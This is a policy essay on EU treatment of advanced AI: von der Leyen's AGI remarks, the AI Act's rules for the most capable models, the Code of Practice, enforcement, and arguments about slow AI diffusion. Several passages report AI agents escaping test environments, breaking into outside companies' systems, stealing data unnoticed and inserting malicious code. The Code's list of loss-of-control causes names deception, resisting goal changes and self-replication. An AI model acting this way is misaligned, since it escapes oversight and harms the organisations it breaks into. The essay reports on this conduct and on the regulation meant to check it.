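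On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. The scientists call her remark "unscientific and inaccurate" in the opening, which a Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces.

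The scientists argued that the three executives profit when people believe human-level AI is close, so their statements are marketing, "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They said the Commission had lent the companies its credibility and helped to inflate a financial bubble by repeating these statements without an independent check. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that the Commission both regulates and buys AI products, so its staff need to judge sellers' claims impartially. The scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark, examine such claims properly in future, and seek impartial scientific evidence.

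The Commission defended the remark by giving it a weaker meaning. A spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. Approaching human reasoning is less than reaching it, but "we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction. The spokesperson also said that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios", a good principle that the Commission had not followed in the Apply AI Strategy a month earlier.

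The press overstated her claim. Combs described it as a statement about superintelligence, a word she hadn't used in the speech, and a columnist at TechCentral.ie asked, "Superintelligent AI? Really?" Enthusiasts exaggerated too. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* took the speech as a sign that the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can voice without being dismissed, had shifted significantly. An official who followed the reaction could reasonably conclude that readers would exaggerate any careful statement about human-level AI.

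Von der Leyen appears to have suffered little lasting damage. The Commission did not withdraw its budget proposal, and ten months after the letter she spoke about advanced AI more strongly than before.

Shrishak and Birhane, two people behind the letter, thought the public was bearing the larger cost. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they pointed to the Commission's internal chatbot project, at about €7 million over three years, and to the nearly €200 million it paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. They also objected to Europe's plan to triple its data centre capacity, because data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

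These figures are a reason to be careful about adopting AI, but they have little to do with AGI. A chatbot for civil servants is what a government would buy if it thought AI was a normal technology. The Commission can therefore drop AGI from its documents and still face accusations of hype. For example, Science|Business reported that Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, appeared to have relied on a discredited study in a speech about AI's benefits for science. She had claimed that AI leads to more patents, which is an ordinary claim about productivity.

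### The prediction and the letter after 2026

Von der Leyen didn't say how anyone would recognise AI that approaches human reasoning, so nobody can judge exactly how accurate her prediction was. It was right about mathematics and programming, and if anything too cautious, since AI has now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The same systems still fail at some tasks that most people find easy. If "human reasoning" includes everyday judgement, one can say that the prediction came only partly true, but "inaccurate" is a poor description of it.

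Some of the evidence was available before the letter. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, to earn a gold medal. According to CADE, the scientists maintained in November that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Some data did exist, though the scientists could fairly have called them narrow or inconclusive.

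The scientists' complaint about how the Commission reached its view is much stronger. The views of three executives who sell AI models or chips are a weak basis for a public forecast, even one that comes true, and the Commission had better evidence available. Around a hundred independent experts, including one nominated by the EU, had contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. In March, the research organisation METR had estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Officials who relied on such work would probably have written a more careful sentence. Amodei himself had been more careful in October 2024, when he wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

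But the scientists also set a standard that no forecast can meet, since nobody can formally prove what a technology will do next year. The same standard would rule out saying confidently that human-level AI is decades away. An executive's financial interest is a good reason to check their claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The scientists' request for independent advice was close to what von der Leyen herself had called for at Bletchley Park.

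### "Pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen had returned to more familiar language before the letter appeared. In her September 2025 State of the Union address, she called European AI crucial for the continent's independence and promoted the gigafactories, as heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported. In June 2026, the month Europeans lost access to some American models, she told G7 leaders and technology executives that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best ones safely. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Reuters.

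Her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, given on 16 September, was much starker. Near the beginning, she said that the "dizzying speed of change and technology" was affecting people's jobs, livelihoods and society. On AI, she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing danger from models that improve themselves (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*). She also mentioned recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments or inserted malicious code into software. Der Spiegel (2026) described an incident at OpenAI in which an agent got onto the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data, and nobody noticed for several days.

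She then turned to what she called "self-recursive models". The usual term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same job faster. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had told Europe that it was time to slow down on such models, and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

The phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. Amodei urged competing developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also wanted them to ask Washington for an exemption from competition law so that they could coordinate. Von der Leyen promised to bring the main developers together to discuss how public authorities could support this,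 but named no companies and gave no date.

In the same address she said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. That is less likely to be true of AI that improves itself, because a developer whose models speed up its own research could pull further ahead each year and keep the best models for itself. Her two positions are consistent if the leading companies slow down and keep selling to Europeans, but Europe doesn't control whether they do either.

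The documents published with the speech show that the Commission's plans reflected little of the warning. The European Commission's short summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three AI initiatives: the meeting with developers, work with partner countries on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers, and projects for industrial AI in sectors such as health and farming. Only the industrial projects had a deadline, November, and they became part of Snabe's blueprint. The Commission's longer report of the same title introduces AI, alongside electric vehicles, clean technology and biotechnology, as an industry in which Europe should lead.

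Safety researchers liked the tone of the address more than its substance. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, told Soares and Jahangir that she had been "unusually direct" about advanced models. But he thought the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for what to do if developers can't show that a system will stay under human control. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface saw the planned meeting as a sign that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI. She warned that expertise in frontier AI builds on itself, so even a continent that mainly applies AI needs enough technical depth to keep up.

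Critics of the technology industry were less pleased. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules as technology companies wanted. Members of the European Parliament were divided, and sceptics among them pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

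The industry had split before she spoke. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei on the day his essay appeared, but on 15 September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely.

Von der Leyen was again relying on Amodei and Altman, ten months after scientists had criticised her for it. This time she said so openly, and she could also point to documented incidents. A call to slow down is harder to dismiss as advertising than a promise of human-level AI, although leading companies could benefit if competition law let them agree on a pace. She also gave no date for human-level AI; the date had been the easiest part of her 2025 remark to attack.

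### Fear of the hype charge, or sincere doubt

Officials may leave AGI out of strategies because they fear the treatment von der Leyen received, or because they doubt that AGI is coming. The incentives favour the first explanation, since an official who writes that AGI may arrive by 2030 risks an open letter and some mockery, while one who leaves it out has so far faced no consequences.

The timing fits less well, because the Apply AI Strategy came out a month before the letter and the earlier strategies came out years before that. Officials could have expected such a reaction, since warnings about hype were common by then. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024), for example, cited a warning by Carnegie's Matt O'Shaughnessy that "hype over AI superintelligence could lead policy astray" and distract from more pressing risks. But an official who read this may have agreed with it. Parliament's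 dismissal of general AI in 2022 also looks more like conviction than fear, because saying nothing would have been safer.

Sincere doubt doesn't explain everything either, because the whole Commission adopted the Action Plan, which mentions a leap towards AGI, and the Commission's president evidently takes that possibility seriously.

The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of whether fear or doubt kept officials quiet about very advanced AI. By then, discussing it had become less embarrassing, because the Commission President and several industry leaders were doing so in public. The evidence had also become stronger. Officials who had kept quiet out of fear should therefore have started to write more frankly, and some of those who had doubts should have changed their minds. Yet Snabe's blueprint of 30 November still contained no measure for AGI. This suggests that neither fear nor doubt is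 a sufficient explanation and that mandates and habit matter more, though ten weeks is a short time and Snabe's job was industrial AI. The Commission's next full AI strategy will be a better test.

Drafts of the existing strategies would be more direct evidence. If a manager cut mentions of AGI from early versions to protect the Commission's credibility, that would suggest fear. A comment that the claim lacked evidence would suggest doubt. If no draft ever mentioned AGI, the drafters probably never considered it. Outsiders can request such documents, as the ICCL did, but EU law lets institutions withhold some records of their internal discussions.

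Researchers could also survey the officials anonymously, asking how likely they think AGI is by 2030 and 2035, and what figures they would be willing to publish. A large gap between the two answers would be a sign of fear, while low figures for both would be a sign of doubt. Researchers could look for quiet preparation too, since an institution that privately expects AGI but is afraid to say so might still hire specialists or run emergency exercises.

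## EU rules for the most capable models as an exception

The Commission's AI strategies contain no plan for an AI system that escapes human control. Since August 2025, however, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has required developers who sell advanced models in the EU, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to guard against this. They must assess whether people could lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine them or take the model off the European market if they fail to do so.

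The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, an approach poorly suited to models that can perform many different tasks with text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council of the EU were still working on the law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy suggested letting developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A month later, the negotiators agreed on binding duties, which were light for most general-purpose models and heavier for the most capable.

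### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. In practice, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of all these models must document how they work, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

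The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition has no upper limit and moves with the frontier, so lawmakers needn't amend it each time AI improves. But capability is hard to measure, so they added a presumption: a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group unless its developer can show otherwise. A common way to estimate the total is:

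training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3 would count as a general-purpose model but be far below the higher threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives almost 4 × 10^25 operations.

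Very few models had passed the 10^25 threshold when negotiators agreed on it. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that had. The threshold becomes less accurate over time because ordinary models begin to exceed it, and smaller models trained on a stronger model's outputs can become dangerous without reaching it. The Commission can correct for both problems by changing the threshold, classifying a smaller model as posing systemic risk, or accepting a developer's argument that a larger one does not.

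Legislators explained their concerns in the law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out its purpose. The most relevant one, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions help with making biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Parliament had called superintelligence a hypothetical concept in 2022, but two years later it helped pass a law that mentions loss of control over AI.

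A recital can guide a court but imposes no duties. Those are in Article 55, under which developers of the most capable models must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

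Article 55 doesn't specify how thorough tests must be or which risks take priority. Those details are in the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Bengio helped draft. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable.

Every developer who signs the safety chapter has to examine four risks:

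- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example if a model helps an amateur make a weapon;
- cyber offence, meaning AI that makes serious attacks on computer systems easier or larger;
- harmful manipulation, in which AI changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The rules list possible causes of losing control over AI, including deception, resistance to having its goals changed, self-replication, self-improvement, and AI that builds better AI on its own. Developers must also look for risks beyond the four that the rules name, including risks to fundamental rights.

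For each risk, a developer works out how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, mostly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so that the developer has decided what to do before a model reaches it. If the risk is too high even with safeguards, the developer must not release the model.

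Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. The Commission has endorsed a code under which companies must forecast when their models will have dangerous capabilities, although it published no such forecasts in its own AI strategies. However, each company defines its own tiers, and the usefulness of its forecasts depends on how well it does so.

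The developer sends the findings to the AI Office in a model report, normally before release. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model. The developer must send a first report within two days if a serious incident badly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it involves a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign at all. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act but must show compliance in another way.

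Much of this is consistent with seeing AI as a normal technology, since Narayanan and Kapoor also favour better monitoring and resilience to shocks. The provisions on self-improvement and resistance to shutdown are harder to reconcile with their view, because these provisions only make sense if the drafters thought a model might one day succeed in acting against its developer's wishes.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

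For the first year of the rules, the AI Office could only talk to developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months before June 2026 seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. On 2 August the Office gained the power to demand such access.

The European Commission can now request documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Refusing a request can itself lead to a fine, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission's *The Commissions’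 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as officials' first choice, with the new powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Limited staff may be another reason for this preference, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026).

In July, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, all of them real companies. Such escapes were rare among the 141,006 test runs it checked, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

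On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for developers of the most capable ones, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman told companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

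In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November officials had also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

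The AI Office has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model over these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission's position was that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The law may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the problem in October, and lawyers disagree about it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. According to Faisal, Commission officials reply that the exemption stops applying once a test has effects outside the laboratory. They have some support from Recital 110, under which systemic risks can arise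 at any stage of a model's life, but a recital can't override an article.

The outcome could depend on which model was involved and when. Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model in the Anthropic cases, and the argument for exemption is strongest for the unreleased model. If the companies win this argument, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model that escapes human control may well do so during testing, when its developer knows least about it.

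Enforcement also depends heavily on what developers disclose. Uuk reports that in November several civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to give the AI Office the means to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Recalls are also limited, because the Commission can make a company switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

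### The rest of the Act treats AI as a product

Most of the Act has little to do with the most capable models. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes it as regulation of "AI systems in use", based on four levels of risk. A few uses are illegal, such as scoring citizens in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or forms part of a medical device. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and almost no requirements apply to spam filters.

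Legislators borrowed this approach from EU product safety law, which covers toys, lifts and machinery. The maker of a hiring tool has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and design it so that a person can overrule or stop it. These duties closely fit the normal-technology framing because they address familiar harms, such as discrimination and faulty equipment, and the main safeguard is a human supervisor. The safety chapter of the Code, by contrast, requires developers to consider what happens if the supervisor can't stop the system.

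| | AI products in use | Most capable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What brings them under the rules | The purpose | Capability, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Typical case | Software that ranks job applicants | A frontier model from OpenAI or Google |
| Typical harm | Discrimination, a faulty device | A cyberattack, a weapon, loss of control |
| Main safeguard | Checks on the product and a human supervisor | Testing before and after release |
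| Enforced by | Mostly national authorities | AI Office |
| Enforceable from | December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk uses | August 2026 |

The last row results from the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they moved the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. They also banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and included the exemption for industrial machinery that Siemens had lobbied for.

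The amendments did not change the date when enforcement against the most capable models begins. A developer can therefore already face a penalty for neglecting the risk that its model escapes control, while the seller of a biased hiring tool has another year before the high-risk rules apply. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late, whereas the Code of Practice was already in use. They probably didn't intend the different dates as a ranking of dangers.

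### A contradiction or a division of labour

The Commission is therefore preparing for two kinds of AI. One group of officials asks developers whether their models could deceive people or improve themselves, while another plans for an economy in which AI raises productivity by a fraction of a percentage point a year. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, which also promotes AI adoption. Virkkunen presented the Apply AI Strategy in October 2025, and ten months later she warned that models had escaped their test environments, according to the OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026).

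The two groups have different advisers. By the time enforcement began, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser was Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for work on verifying and controlling AI systems. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career studying catastrophic risks. Von der Leyen's adviser on industrial AI came from Siemens.

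This arrangement is reasonable if the two groups are answering different questions. Aviation regulators study how planes crash while transport ministries forecast passenger numbers, and neither needs the other's figures. A safety regulator has to guard against unlikely events that a budget forecaster can leave out. AI can also be dangerous without transforming the economy, as when agents broke into Hugging Face with no visible effect on European growth.

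EU law also makes an exception only for AI that goes badly wrong, not for the economic effects of AI that works extremely well. The AI Act gives the Commission power over models, not over wages or taxes, and its safety chapter does not list mass unemployment among its four risks. A model that did most office work safely and cheaply could therefore comply with every rule in that chapter.

The argument that the Commission is contradicting itself starts from the fact that AI's risks and its effect on growth both depend on how capable it becomes. Aviation safety doesn't depend on passenger forecasts, but a model that could do AI research by itself would matter to both regulators and economists. The Code lists this ability as a possible route to losing control, and in the growth models it makes growth accelerate. The official growth estimates leave out the automation of AI research, although Uuk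 reports that the AI Office briefed an advisory body on it in November.

The two policies could also conflict in practice. The Commission wants hospitals and factories to adopt AI quickly, and many will build on the most capable general models. If the AI Office recalled one of these models, they would lose access to it, much as Europeans lost access to some American models in June. The Apply AI Strategy's annexes include no plan for this, so faster adoption would increase the disruption caused by a recall, the AI Office's strongest power.

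The division of labour is a convincing reason for a regulator and a forecaster to give unlikely events different weight, but a much weaker reason for them to start from different information. The two sides do at least meet, as they did on 18 November at the AI Board, which brings together officials from the member states. The Board heard Snabe describe his plans for industry and also heard a presentation of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Snabe's blueprint came out twelve days later without a measure for AGI, although it was probably almost finished by the time of the meeting.

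Confidentiality is an obstacle to closer cooperation because developers' reports contain trade secrets. But the AI Office could combine the dates when several companies expect to reach their next risk tiers into a range, without company names, and pass it to the Commission's economists.

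## The case for the framing: technologies spread slowly

The best argument for treating AI as a normal technology is that new technologies have usually taken decades to raise productivity, with much of the delay coming after the technology already worked. The Commission's economists could therefore reasonably forecast slow growth even if they knew when developers expect their next leap in capability.

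### Four stages with separate speed limits

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. In slides of the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and, much later, software becomes extremely personalised.

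Methods can improve quickly when a computer can simulate the task. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving produces better data, but the process took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Many products also need knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular office actually handles complaints, so the learning has to be repeated in each sector and sometimes in each organisation.

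Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing is harder to grade because there is no single right answer, and automating that kind of work would change the profession much more.

They conclude that a sudden leap in AI methods wouldn't cause a sudden leap in the economy. Narayanan (2026) went further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers. He agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models could eventually do a wide range of economically valuable work even if they never improved. But people would first have to make the models reliable, connect them to existing systems, supply the unwritten knowledge and change the rules,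 which he thought might take a couple of decades.

Narayanan thinks the theory is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but expects self-improvement to help most with goals that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. A new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

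Narayanan also told his audience that AI is transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which meets the usual definition of transformative AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also call it transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, so their main disagreement with people who expect an economic explosion is about timing.

### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Factories then typically had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried its power to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft, so they gained little. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

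The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, but this required new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that the benefits took about 40 years to show up in productivity.

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor, and slowed again about a decade later.

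A handful of technologies is a small sample, and the delays may be getting shorter. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but adopted newer ones much sooner. AI users also need less new equipment than electricity users did, since people can reach AI through phones and computers they already own.

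Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. They discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But they note that computers were expensive, whereas chatbots are free to try, and that the survey counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as an adopter. This is a good reason to measure hours of use, though their argument would weaken if people began to use AI agents all day, as many programmers already do.

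### Ding on spreading and inventing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the strongest case for an adoption strategy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than from inventing it or dominating the newest industry.

In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this partly to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't. Ding points out that the United States spread computing more widely and trained more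 people to use it. He recommends investing in broad technical education and common standards rather than concentrating on a few elite laboratories.

Ding's argument is encouraging for a continent with few frontier developers. It also supports some of the less glamorous items in the EU's plans, such as the skills academy, innovation hubs and test facilities. If Ding is right, training 100,000 competent AI engineers could be worth more than building a European model that briefly tops a ranking.

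Two differences between AI and earlier technologies weaken the case. A European firm that uses a frontier model over the internet depends on the supplier every day, whereas a factory that bought an American machine tool in 1890 owned it. Ding also assumes that a country needs many people with engineering skills to put the technology to use. If AI agents took over most of the engineering, a large trained workforce would be less of an advantage.

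### How far AI has spread in European firms

Every year, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. It counts a firm as an AI user if the firm uses at least one of several listed technologies. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, the share of these firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. Based on the yearly figures in Luxtoday (2025), more than half of that growth came between 2024 and 2025.

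AI use varies widely between EU countries. In 2025 the share of businesses using AI was 42% in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, but 8.5% in Bulgaria, 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Poland's share was roughly that of the whole EU four years earlier. Use varies about as much by firm size, with around 17% of small firms, 30% of medium-sized ones and 55% of large ones using AI.

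The newest figures are much higher. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) records a rise of 17 percentage points in a year and finds that 83% of firms with at least 100 employees use AI. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives a figure about twice Eurostat's for 2025, but it is a year newer and includes mid-sized companies too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises, so the two aren't directly comparable.

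Finland's rapid uptake of AI is weaker evidence against slow diffusion than it first appears. The share of Finnish firms using AI rose from about one in six to more than half in five years, while American factories took about two decades to go from under 5% electric power to more than half. But the American figure is a share of all factory power, while the Finnish figure includes any firm that uses at least one AI tool. The most common uses across the EU in 2025 were analysing text (11.8% of firms), creating images, video or audio (9.5%) and generating language (8.8%). Firms can add most of these to their existing work without reorganising it, much as a factory owner could attach an electric motor to the old shaft.

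Evidence on productivity is positive but modest. Aldasoro and colleagues found a 4% productivity gain and no sign that firms cut jobs in the short run. The gains were larger in medium-sized and large firms, and in those that also invested in training, software and data. The theory would predict this, because these firms were changing more than their software.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni 2026), written for the association of European chambers of commerce, found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity in data for 2021 to 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. Colajanni's fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences between countries, so the link can't arise solely because Denmark is richer than Romania, but it could still arise because growing businesses bought more AI. She also found that small and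 medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country she studied.

Only 21% of EU firms that use generative AI already see benefits, according to Euronews' *IA générative* (2026). Managers' impressions are a rough measure, since AI may save time that nobody records, but the figure suggests that far more firms have adopted generative AI than have benefited from it so far.

### The theory against the evidence of 2026

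More than a billion people now use AI, about four years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet took roughly 14 years to reach a billion users after the World Wide Web opened. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still thinks people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Adoption can be both fast and normal if many people make small changes to how they work.

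Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, because customers have to find the product worth paying for. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is only around 0.04% of world output, but if it tripled every year, it would pass 1% in three years. OpenAI alone would then take in more than the world now spends on many large industries. Fortune's report gives some reason to doubt that revenue will grow that fast, since it had hardly changed in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

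The best recent evidence for slow diffusion is about reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions they had written in groups of four similar ones. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the questions in a group.

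Small error rates add up when an automated process has many steps. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step invoicing process right 97% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it will finish the process without a mistake only 54% of the time. A company may then need someone to check everything, which uses up much of the saving from automation.

The test probably makes everyday reliability look worse than it is, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a bigger problem for a robot than for an accounting program. The best model was consistent on 92.4% of the groups. Reliability is a barrier now, but the test doesn't show whether it will take two years or twenty to overcome.

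Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He illustrates the difference between accuracy and reliability with an agent that is right 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks, but if it might fail at any task, the company can't safely let it do any of them unsupervised.

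Total employment has changed little so far. In May 2026, when Thompson assessed the theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, US unemployment was below 5% and growth was about average. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, with almost no effect on earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots rather than agents.

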